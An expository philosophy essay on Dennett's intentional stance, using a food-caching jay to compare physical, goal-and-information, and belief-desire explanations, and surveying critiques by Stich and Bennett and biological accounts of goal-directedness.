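# Dennett's intentional stance and the explanation of goal-directed behaviour without mental content

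## What is being asked when behaviour is explained by goals

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and argued that it is justified if it predicts well, whether applied to a person, an animal or a machine. People explain most everyday actions this way, for example by saying that someone took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and thought it would rain. Biologists and engineers often describe a system by a goal and the information it holds, and treat learning as gaining information, without mentioning belief. Philosophers disagree about what either kind of description commits a speaker to, particularly whether anything in the head must correspond to the word "belief".

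### One bird, three descriptions

A jay buries a peanut in sand at the third of four sites and flies off. Somebody then removes the peanut. A day later the jay returns to the third site and digs, though the peanut's smell cannot have drawn it there.

The scene is invented, but it closely resembles real experiments. In *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, Clayton, Emery and Dickinson describe letting jays hide food in sand-filled ice-cube trays and emptying the trays before the birds returned, so the jays had only memory to guide their search. A day is not a long delay for a jay, since *Time in mind*, a review of research on the perception and memory of time, describes tests 124 hours after hiding. Having four sites also helps. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* points out that these birds almost always search somewhere, so with only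 two sites nobody can tell whether a bird is drawn to one or avoiding the other.

A neuroscientist could describe the jay's return as a chain of physical causes, without saying that the bird is after food. Burying the peanut changed something in the bird's brain, and the change lasted overnight. The next day, light from the tray reached the bird's eyes, nerve cells fired in a pattern that depended on the earlier change, and muscles contracted in an order that took the bird to site three. Researchers know some links in this chain. According to *Why might animals remember?*, birds' memory for their caches depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that human memory for past events also relies on.

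Someone else might leave out the anatomy and describe the jay by a goal, getting food, and some stored information. Calling the behaviour goal-directed means claiming that it tends toward that outcome from different starting points and despite disturbance. For example, the jay would still end up digging where it put the food if it started from another perch or had a brick in its way. The stored information is a lasting internal state that can guide the later search and would have been different if the jay had buried the peanut at site one.

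Experiments can separate the two parts of this description, which is a reason to keep both. Clayton and Dickinson let jays hide peanuts in one tray and dog kibbles in another, then fed them one of the two foods in powdered form. The jays afterwards searched more in the tray where they had hidden the other food, though both trays were empty. The meal had presumably changed which food they sought without changing their information about the trays. A learned link between a tray and a food might have produced the same result, so a harder test followed. The jays hid both foods in each of two trays, dug up the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other, and then ate powdered kibbles. A bird relying on a learned link would favour the tray where it had met peanuts most often, which was the one it had already emptied of them. The jays instead favoured the other tray, and searched the side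 where the peanuts should still have been.

Chickadees, small North American songbirds, show the same separation. In *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds*, Applegate, Aronov and Goldberg (2022) built an arena with 64 holes under rubber flaps and tracked where the birds hid and looked for seeds. While hiding seeds, the birds avoided holes that already contained food. When the feeders closed after a two-minute delay and the birds had to rely on their caches, they sought out the holes that contained food. According to their analysis, the birds used a single memory of what was where in opposite ways, depending on what they were doing.

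Most people would say, without thinking, that the jay wants the peanut and believes it is at site three. This is a full intentional ascription because it credits the bird with a desire and a belief and specifies what each is about. Under this description, the jay's digging is reasonable given what it believes, but the jay is mistaken because the peanut is gone.

These descriptions are compatible, since a bird with beliefs also has a brain. But a single trip to site three is evidence for little more than the chain of causes. Applegate and colleagues found that each chickadee had stable favourite areas, with some birds preferring the centre of the arena and some the edges, and that a bird was roughly ten times more likely to hide a seed right beside the last place it had visited. On one trip, a jay that always starts at site three would look just like a jay that remembers. Clayton and colleagues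 cite a stronger reason for caution from the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who watched solitary wasps stocking their nests. The sequence looked purposeful, but small changes to the scene disrupted all of it, and later work showed that it was an innate routine. The goal-and-information description is therefore justified only if it still fits the jay's behaviour when the site, food and appetite change. Whether a jay that passes these tests also has a belief is a separate question.

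### Aboutness, content and opacity

Beliefs and desires are about something, and philosophers call this feature intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* opens with the example of a thought about a piano. The term can mislead newcomers because "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose", but purposes are only one case of intentionality. A regret or a memory is also about something, even though a person can have one without intending anything.

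The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the notion of intentionality, or aboutness, into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that all mental states have it and nothing else does, and he was struck by how odd a relation it is. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, illustrates this by noting that a person can ride a horse only if there is a horse, but can want to ride a unicorn even though there are none. The conquistador Ponce de León searched for a fountain of youth that did not exist. Similarly, the jay digs for a peanut that somebody else has taken.

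Mental content is what a mental state represents. The content of a belief can be true or false, and the content of a desire can be satisfied or unsatisfied. The standard way to state content is with a "that" clause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a woman called Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, the former French prime minister, is a Socialist. The content of her belief is "Lionel Jospin is a Socialist". Someone else could hope that he is a Socialist, or fear it. Belief, hope and fear are different attitudes to the same content. Philosophers call such attitudes, to the effect that something is so or should be, propositional attitudes. If the jay believes that there is a peanut at site three, it has a propositional attitude.

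What a person believes about a thing can depend on how the thing is named or described. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus, but Ava, who does not know this, can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Swapping the names would turn a true report of her belief into a false one, so belief reports, as we normally make them, are called referentially opaque. Reports of kicking are transparent, because any true name or description of the victim will do. If Jacques Chirac kicked Jospin, and Jospin was the prime minister, then Chirac kicked the prime minister.

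Opacity becomes awkward with a bird. Suppose site three is also the site nearest the door. "The jay dug at site three" and "the jay dug at the site nearest the door" are then either both true or both false. But does the jay believe that the food is at site three, that it is nearest the door, or just that it is *there*? Ava could answer such a question, but the jay cannot. Allen reports that Dennett and two other philosophers, Stephen Stich and Alexander Rosenberg, have raised a version of this worry about dogs. They object that "Fido believes that a squirrel ran up the tree" brings in the human concept of a squirrel, with connections (to rats, say) that mean nothing to Fido, and they doubt that such imprecise attributions have much scientific value. Allen thinks the worry is overblown. He argues that by carefully comparing what dogs and people can tell apart, a researcher could describe the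 dog's belief at greater length and rule out the misleading associations one by one. That seems right as a way to narrow down the content of the belief, but it doesn't show that exactly one candidate must remain.

Opacity is also a poor test for having a mind. The number eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been fewer. The swap fails here as it did with Ava, and nobody's beliefs come into it. (Allen, who takes the example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, gives it with nine planets; Pluto was still one in 2001.)

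### Prediction, explanation and truth

Suppose a researcher writes that the jay believes there is a peanut at site three. One can ask whether the attribution predicts what the jay will do, whether it explains what the jay did, and whether it is literally true. The answers can differ, but people tend to conflate the questions, partly because the answers usually agree in the human case.

Prediction without explanation is the easiest case to find. Each chickadee's favourite areas were stable enough to serve as the baseline forecast of where it would hide its next seed. This forecast is better than guessing, but it doesn't explain why one bird prefers the edge and another the middle.

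The reverse case, something with the form of an explanation but no predictive power, is more dangerous because it sounds so convincing. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, a paper on how researchers can study animal minds, describes how to produce such explanations for any behaviour: think up a belief and a desire that would have led to it, and attribute both. Perhaps the jay dug at site three because it wanted a dust bath and thought the sand was finest there, or because it wanted to annoy the experimenter. Since some pair fits every action, the fit is no evidence for the explanation, and a pair chosen to fit today's digging doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination, so a change in one can always be offset by a change in the other. Bennett's remedy is to constrain them separately. Beliefs must vary in a regular way with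 what the animal can sense, and basic desires must stay the same, change slowly, or change for reasons an observer can check, such as a full stomach.

An attribution that passes this test both predicts and, on Bennett's view, explains, but he does not think it straightforwardly follows that the attribution is true. He assumes that physical causes probably account for every movement an animal makes, leaving no gaps for beliefs to fill. He concludes that belief and desire explain a movement not by naming its causes but by bringing it under a generalisation about what the animal does whenever it is in a certain condition. He also accepts Dennett's argument that two different accounts of what an animal thinks may fit equally well, with no fact about which is correct. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), Bennett adds that a fact about the surroundings cannot explain behaviour unless the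 animal somehow registers it. The peanut's having been at site three affects what the jay does today only because something in the jay retains a trace of it.

A critic might reply that a false statement explains nothing, so anyone who accepts the explanation has already accepted that the belief is real. This may be right, but it is a substantial claim about explanation that needs an argument, and accurate predictions of where the jay will dig do not provide one.

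### Neutral is not the same as mindless

Describing the jay by its goals and the information it holds is mind-neutral, meaning that the description does not state whether the jay has a mind. A mindless description would deny that it has one. The two are easy to confuse and often differ by only one word. "The jay has stored information about site three" is neutral, but adding "merely" before "stored" makes the sentence deny that the jay has a mind.

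Describing a system without mentioning a mind does not imply that it lacks one, as definitions of learning show. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* discusses a proposal by Barron and colleagues, who collected 58 definitions of learning from different fields and offered a common one: processing information derived from experience to update a system's properties. A person learning a telephone number fits this definition, so fitting it cannot imply having no mind. The neutral vocabulary still excludes some things. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* requires that stored information inform the selection of actions, so a footprint in mud would not count, because the mud does not use it to select any action.

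Jay researchers themselves show this restraint when they credit the birds with "episodic-like" memory. The term means that the birds remember what they hid, where and when, but it leaves open whether they relive the experience of hiding it.

An explanation that doesn't mention the mind may still rely on states that are about something, however. Allen counts information as intentional in the philosophical sense, since information is always about something. This is harmless if "about" is meant weakly, in the way that smoke means fire and the jay's altered brain means that a peanut went into the sand at site three. But a belief can be wrong, unlike smoke, and Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, observes that attempts to build mental content out of such natural signs have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. If the jay's stored state leads it to an empty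 hole today, the neutral description does not settle whether that state is false or is an accurate trace of yesterday that the bird is still acting on.

Four positions give different accounts of what the attributions to the jay commit us to:

- On Dennett's view, as *Interrogating artificial agency* summarises it, whether the jay has beliefs comes down to whether we can appropriately use the intentional stance to understand it.
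- The mind-neutral position keeps the goal and the stored information and takes no stand on belief.
- Realists about inner causes hold that beliefs and goals are states inside the animal that produce its behaviour, and *Naturalising Agent Causation* goes as far as claiming that neural patterns have causal power solely because of what they mean to the organism.
- The no-content position holds that an animal can direct its behaviour at things without representing them as being one way or another, a capacity that the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, whose work *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* discusses, call "ur-intentionality".

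## Dennett's view of belief as reliable predictability

If a jay's having a belief comes down to whether the intentional stance suits it, we need to know what taking that stance involves and what counts as success. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains the method with the example of playing chess against a computer. He describes three ways a person could predict the computer's next move, and calls each one a stance.

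### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who knows the program can take the design stance and predict its move by working through its instructions. Anyone who takes this stance assumes that each part does its job, whether the parts are strategy-generating routines or single transistors, so the prediction fails if something breaks. People take the same stance when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin, though they may not know what is inside the typewriter.

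Predicting the breakdown itself requires the physical stance, in which we predict from the machine's actual physical condition and the laws of nature, without assuming anything about what the machine is for. We usually fall back on it when the trouble is obvious, as when the computer is full of flood water. In principle, we could also use it to predict the chess move by tracing the input energy through the circuits until a reply came out on paper, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this.

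Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can still use the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the computer has about the position, and expecting the computer to make it. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that its design is good, so a weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken. The stance also gives no clear answer when several moves are equally good, or when the opponent is too weak a player to find the best one.

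The same person can switch between the three stances, treating the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a physical object when repairing it. In 1971 Dennett called the choice pragmatic, and said that anyone could refuse to take the intentional stance "and accept its checkmates". He thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it helped explain and predict its behaviour. He added that calling them "information" instead would leave the predictions unchanged.

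### The recipe

Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a series of steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

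The recipe easily gives the right prediction for the jay. The jay buried a peanut at site three and was elsewhere when somebody took it, so it ought to believe the peanut is still there. It also ought to want food. A rational agent with that belief and desire would dig at site three.

Dennett gives rules for working out what a system ought to believe. The main one is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. We often rely on this rule without noticing. If someone watched a gun being loaded and then says he didn't know it was loaded, we need a very good explanation before we believe him. The rule attributes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which Dennett traces back to true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar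 and that he seems to see a snake. The jay's mistake would have a similar origin, since it did bury a peanut there.

To attribute desires, one starts with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to them. Language complicates this, because nobody could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not ask for one. Dennett suspects that having to put our wants and beliefs into words makes them look more exact than they were, and that this tempts us to imagine beliefs as sentences stored in the head. If he is right, the precision of English may be part of the reason it is hard to say exactly what the jay believes.

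One starts by assuming that the system believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, then lowers this estimate of its rationality to fit the evidence.

The resulting predictions are often coarse. The strategy can't forecast the exact words of a politician's speech, though one may still be confident about which side he will take. In chess, it might narrow the legal moves to half a dozen reasonable ones. Dennett claims that the strategy also works on most mammals, on fish and insects, and even on clams. He then discusses an apple tree that is "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

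To count as a believer, a thing must be one whose behaviour we can predict better by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Without this requirement, even the lectern Dennett is speaking from could qualify. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the belief and desire were picked to fit, like the jay's supposed wish for a dust bath. The lectern therefore doesn't qualify, because the attribution adds no predictive power.

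### What the Martian would miss

This answer leaves Dennett open to an objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. The intentional stance may add predictive power only because people can't predict behaviour well enough from physics. Martians who could predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles would see no brokers or bids on Wall Street, yet could work out the Dow Jones closing average days ahead. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. If belief exists only for observers who need the intentional stance, then for the Martians we have no beliefs.

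Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is there whether or not they look for it. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with many other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have responded in almost the same way. A Martian could presumably calculate each of these alternatives. It would still have no reason to group them together, because they are alike in being ways of ordering 500 shares, not in how anyone's fingers move.

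Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and an Earthling. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and the Earthling gathers from her side of the conversation that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the slowing of the car at a junction five miles off, without which it would have crashed. To a Martian with no notion of belief, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

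When Dennett gave this argument in Oxford, a member of the audience pointed out that the Martian could predict the Earthling's prediction too, as one more physical event. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled by how a creature with so little information had produced a sentence that came true. He also admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as something that believes and wants. He thinks this helps his case, since any beings who predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, even if they might not see us that way.

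The argument makes a good case that human behaviour has a regularity that does not depend on the observer's limitations. Dennett openly takes the further step of saying that belief consists in nothing more than fitting such a regularity. He holds that really believing something is just being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He treats it as a separate empirical question whether a matching arrangement of brain states produces the regularity. In 1981 he expected some version of that idea to prove correct, but he objected to people who thought it had to be correct.

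### Noisy bar codes and the Game of Life

This view relies heavily on the idea of a pattern, but people can see patterns that aren't real, as they do in clouds. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test for telling real patterns from apparent ones, and explains it with six small images. The same program produced all six. It printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, and added different amounts of random noise to different images. In one image the bars are almost perfect. In two others a quarter of the dots are noise, but the bars are still visible. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell there had been bars.

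Suppose someone has to send an image to a friend. Reporting every dot as black or white takes 900 bits and works for any image. The nearly perfect image can be sent in fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A pattern is real, then, if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds it.

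Dennett does not calculate how many bits the description saves, but the amount depends heavily on the noise. It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. If nine dots break the rule, listing them takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots break it, listing all 225 takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the whole image. A better code uses the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. By the standard formula from information theory, an error rate of p requires −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot. When p is a quarter, that is about 0.81 bits per dot, or roughly 730 for the image, plus a few for the rule, so the bars still pass the test, though not by much. When half the dots are wrong, the code needs 900 bits again, and there is no pattern left to describe.

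For many purposes, "bars with 25% noise" is all we need to know, without the exceptions. Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs is similar, because it outlines what someone will do and treats the rest as noise.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to agents. The game advances in steps on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error, so the physical stance works perfectly here.

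Some arrangements of cells behave like single objects. Five cells in the right shape make a "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid, and another arrangement, an "eater", destroys a glider in four steps. Someone who talks of gliders and eaters has moved to the design stance. Predictions become much quicker but slightly risky, because stray debris can wreck a glider. One could in principle build a universal computer from such parts, though it would need around ten trillion cells and, at a millimetre per cell, a screen three kilometres across. That computer could play chess. An observer who realised it was playing chess could work out White's best move instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. According to Dennett, this saves no more calculation than we save every day, as when we predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick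 at him.

These examples are his reply to the charge that belief is only a useful fiction. Someone who bets on the bars when predicting what comes next in a noisy series will do better than chance. If the bars were an illusion, he would go broke. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. People have got rich by selling those patterns, but not by betting on them. He also holds that patterns of this sort have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does.

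The reply is strong against the view that belief talk tracks nothing, but weaker against the view that it tracks something real by means of a false description. Dennett himself mentions economists' perfectly rational traders with perfect information, an idealisation that helps with prediction although no such traders exist. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and suggests a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is well instantiated, a short program can compute the interpretation. The program's length then depends on the link between the system and the pattern, and not only on how briefly one can describe the data.

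### Between realism and instrumentalism

Instrumentalism about belief is the view that beliefs are only devices for prediction, while realism is the view that they really exist. Dennett's position lies somewhere between the two, and it is hard to state precisely, partly because he kept rewording it.

Dennett's early wording is more instrumentalist than his later wording. In his essay collection *Brainstorms* (1978), he writes of "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Stich (2011) quotes this passage against him in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s reprinted in Stich's collected papers. Elsewhere Dennett classed beliefs as *abstracta*, constructs that we calculate with, as opposed to *illata*, entities that a theory posits as actually existing. Yet a few pages later he put the ordinary notion of belief midway between the two. Stich complains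 that the target "refuses to stay still".

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett admits that he had sometimes invited a more relativist reading and says that he wants to discourage it. Taking the stance is optional, but how well it would work is an objective matter. He now calls anything that the stance predicts reliably and extensively a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", whereas ten years earlier he had declined to say that such systems really have beliefs. In *Real Patterns* he describes his view as mild realism. He compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract but worth positing because they help us describe real forces. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. He ends the paper by asking whether his view makes him a realist or an instrumentalist, and declines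 to answer because he finds the view clearer than either label.

That was typical of Dennett, who says in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993) that he is "shy" about drawing ultimate conclusions about reality and would rather work out what follows from ordinary science. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, advises him to drop the word "stance" because he thinks it makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is.

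Stich describes a case that is difficult for either wording. Dennett had conceded that our view of certain people as believers would be upset if we found out that they were organic puppets, controlled remotely from Mars. But as Stich points out, the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If discovering a transceiver in their heads would make us stop attributing beliefs to them, then our ordinary concept of belief depends on what goes on inside. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that versatile behaviour severely limits what the inside can be like. This rules out anything as simple as a thermostat, but it does not obviously rule out the puppets, whose behaviour has a complicated enough source, though it is on Mars rather than in their heads.

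### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett argues that the intentional stance works for people and animals because evolution designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He calls this answer true and brief but "strikingly uninformative", since it doesn't explain how the machinery does this.

On Dennett's view, a creature can act for good reasons without having them in mind. A clam has an excellent reason to keep its shell shut until danger has passed, and natural selection favoured clams that did so, but no clam has to have thought of the reason. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett places such regularities between the motion of planets, which just happens according to law, and the conduct of someone who consults a rule. A wise rule can shape a system that contains no statement of it, just as birds' wings respect principles of aerodynamics that aren't written down anywhere in the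 bird. Dennett later called this "competence without comprehension", and he called the unrepresented reasons "free-floating rationales".

The idea also explains why Dennett did not regard the intentional stance as a finished psychology. In *Intentional Systems* he predicted that if one asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but we learn nothing from it about how they multiply, and it would hold equally well for Martians. He says that a theorist who describes something in the brain as a signal or a command takes out a loan of intelligence, because something has to read the signal or obey the command. The theorist has to repay the loan by showing how parts with less and less understanding could do the job together.

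Dennett accepts that if competent behaviour can come about without comprehension, the success of an intentional prediction does not support any particular account of what is going on inside. We would expect the jay to dig in the right place if it represents the peanut and its reason for digging, but also if selection had produced the right movements in some other way.

### People who reason badly

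Dennett's method of predicting behaviour starts by assuming perfect rationality, and people fall well short of it. Stich considers this a devastating problem because we describe one another's mistakes in terms of belief all the time, and he thinks these descriptions would make no sense on Dennett's account.

One of his examples is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. According to Dennett's early papers, when a prediction fails we look first for missing information or unexpected desires, and question the person's rationality only later. But we would suppose that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. Similarly, an astronaut may put his craft into a spin because he forgot about the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. He had the belief but failed to use it, which a perfectly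 rational agent could not do.

Stich finds two lines of defence in Dennett's writings. The hard line is to say that when people depart from rationality there is no coherent account of what they believe. This is plausible for someone deeply deluded, but it is plainly wrong about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Nor will evolution close the gap. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, and a false one may be more useful. An animal that has been ill once after eating something might do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, and most of those beliefs would be false. (Dennett came back to this question much later. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, start from the presumption that true beliefs are adaptive, and separate false beliefs that come from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that arise when the system is working normally.)

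The soft line starts from perfect rationality, then makes allowances for flaws such as a poor memory or weak arithmetic, so that beliefs can be attributed to an imperfect agent. Dennett's 1981 reply went in this direction. He granted that we learn much about people's failings from experience and adjust our attributions to fit, but insisted that all of this is "laid over" a framework of norms. He had earlier been wary of building a permitted amount of error into the concept of belief, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal if it contains no more than a set number of illegal moves.

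Stich prefers the soft line but doubts that the ideal is needed even there. On his own theory, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. We therefore measure other people against ourselves. This explains why we can still tell what someone believes when he makes familiar mistakes, but become unsure when he is irrational in a way we cannot imagine in ourselves. Stich also asks what the ideal is supposed to require, for example whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there.

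I think the soft reply is enough to save the intentional stance as a practical method, since we can start with an ideal and correct it. But it concedes more than Dennett sometimes allowed. Psychologists predict particular errors of reasoning, and to do so they need to know about human habits of thought, because they can't work out from the ideal which mistake a person will make.

### How definite the contents are

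Even a believer whose behaviour is predictable may not have one correct list of beliefs. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. The schemes agree on most things, and both predict her behaviour far better than chance. Where they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones. In one serious case, Brown expects Ella to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett thinks that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's scheme is the correct one, because Jones can write off his failure as noise, just as Brown wrote off his failures to predict what Ella would order for dinner. If neither can improve his scheme by studying its errors, there may be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

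Dennett took Bennett to be an opponent who held that attributions of content can always be highly determinate. Bennett says this is a misreading. In 1990 he had already accepted Dennett's case for some indeterminacy, and he has no opinion about how much there is.

Bennett criticises Dennett's method for making the step from behaviour to content look like guesswork with a few mild constraints. He thinks a researcher can be much more disciplined. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when a leopard is nearby. We cannot tell from one call whether it wants its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby or only to climb a tree. But suppose it calls in a range of situations where the others could use the information in different ways, and climbing is only sometimes the right response. Then the calls all get the others to behave suitably for a nearby leopard, and this common effect supports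 attributing the richer desire, that they believe a leopard is nearby. Bennett's unity condition rests on the same demand for something that unites otherwise different episodes.

Dennett and Bennett also disagree about mistakes. An animal that snaps at flies sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have correctly believed that something small and dark was there. Dennett holds that we can attribute an error to the animal only by appealing to what evolution selected the behaviour for. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it evidently wants flies, and snapping at the bark was a mistake. He adds that people attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before anybody had a theory of evolution.

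Bennett's method suits the jay well. If the bird seeks peanuts in many places and by different means, but does not dig where it has seen someone take the food, we have grounds for saying that it is mistaken about the peanut when it digs at site three. Those grounds would still leave some freedom in how to word the belief, and neither philosopher needs more indeterminacy than that.

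## Goals, stored information and learning without a claim about minds

The jay's behaviour fits more than one wording of its belief, so a researcher may prefer to leave the belief out and describe the bird only by its goal and its information. This mind-neutral stance is useful only if we can explain what it is to have a goal or hold information without relying on desires and beliefs. Modern attempts to define goals in this way date from the 1940s, and Bennett added an account of information in 1976.

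### Three uses of "goal" in biology

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three things a biologist might mean by saying that the jay digs in order to get food. The broadest is that the digging tends towards an endpoint that the bird reliably reaches despite obstacles. Mid-twentieth-century biologists used "goal-directed" in this sense to describe a salmon's return to its home stream, the regulation of body temperature and a tadpole's growth into a frog.

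Researchers on animal cognition usually call behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from states in the animal that resemble beliefs and desires. An insect flying towards a light would count in the broad sense but not in theirs. Evolutionary biologists often talk as if an organism were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the young will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them, without having to suppose that any rat has had this thought.

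Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, as hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* show. A *Portia* can reach its prey by a long detour, losing sight of it on the way, and it appears to scan the terrain carefully before it sets off. In experiments that Okasha describes, the spider chose its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether there were horizontal lines in its field of vision. Explaining the detour by a plan would therefore be wrong, although the spider seems to be planning a route, but it would still be true that its movements tend towards its prey from many starting points and around many obstacles.

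In the mind-neutral stance, "goal" has this broad sense, so a claim that a system has a goal can remain true even if the system turns out not to plan. But the broad sense may be too easy to satisfy.

### Persistence and plasticity

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined goal-directedness in terms of negative feedback, an idea central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A system with negative feedback responds to its distance from a target by acting to reduce that distance, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) wanted an account that would apply equally to people, to organisms incapable of intentions and to machines. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended an account of this kind in 1977.

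Nagel looked for two features, which Okasha calls plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach the outcome by different routes and from different starting points. It has persistence if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%, though nobody supposes that the kidneys want anything. Someone who has drunk a lot passes more water, and someone who has been sweating passes less, so the blood returns to the same level from either direction.

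Nagel also argued against two rival views. The first ties every goal to an intention or a similar inner state. He replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire to be a frog in any useful sense. The second, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is that a process has a goal if an evolved programme guides it to an endpoint. Nagel pointed out that the knee reflex is programmed too, though nobody would credit it with a goal. He added that we can recognise a goal-directed process without ever seeing its programme. Okasha rejects this last argument because it confuses how we recognise something with what makes it the thing it is. For example, we can recognise gold by its colour even though its colour doesn't make it gold.

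A marble in a bowl is a problem for Nagel's own view. Wherever we release it on the side of the bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, and if we push it away it rolls back. To exclude such cases, Nagel borrowed a further condition from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. How much a man drinks doesn't by itself determine how much his kidneys excrete, and in a sick man the two amounts don't match. But the marble's position in the bowl directly determines the force that returns it.

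Lifelike movement can be just as misleading. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which the physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains and then snake-like structures. When a plastic bead attached to one end of a snake, the snake swam around picking up loose spheres, and it went faster as it grew. Aranson joked that it had a bad temper and appeared to hunt. But beim Graben describes its swimming as erratic, and anything moving erratically through loose particles will run into some of them. Before crediting the snake with the goal of catching spheres, we would want to see it change course to reach a sphere that had been moved, or go round an obstacle in its path.

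A more serious problem is that a system may have a goal it cannot reach. A salmon still swims towards its home stream when the stream has dried up. It has no endpoint to reach and gets no signal from the stream, so Okasha concludes that feedback alone cannot define a goal. Persistence isn't a reliable mark of human goals either, since people often lose interest or give up.

Behaviour also does not always show which outcome is the goal. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that these movements keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought that the function of the behaviour was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks that it is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either view, the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved differs from the outcome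 that the plankton track from moment to moment. The jay's digging likewise has several outcomes, since it moves sand, uncovers food and helps the bird survive. Feeding the bird beforehand can rule out moving sand as the goal, because a jay with only that goal would dig just as eagerly after a meal.

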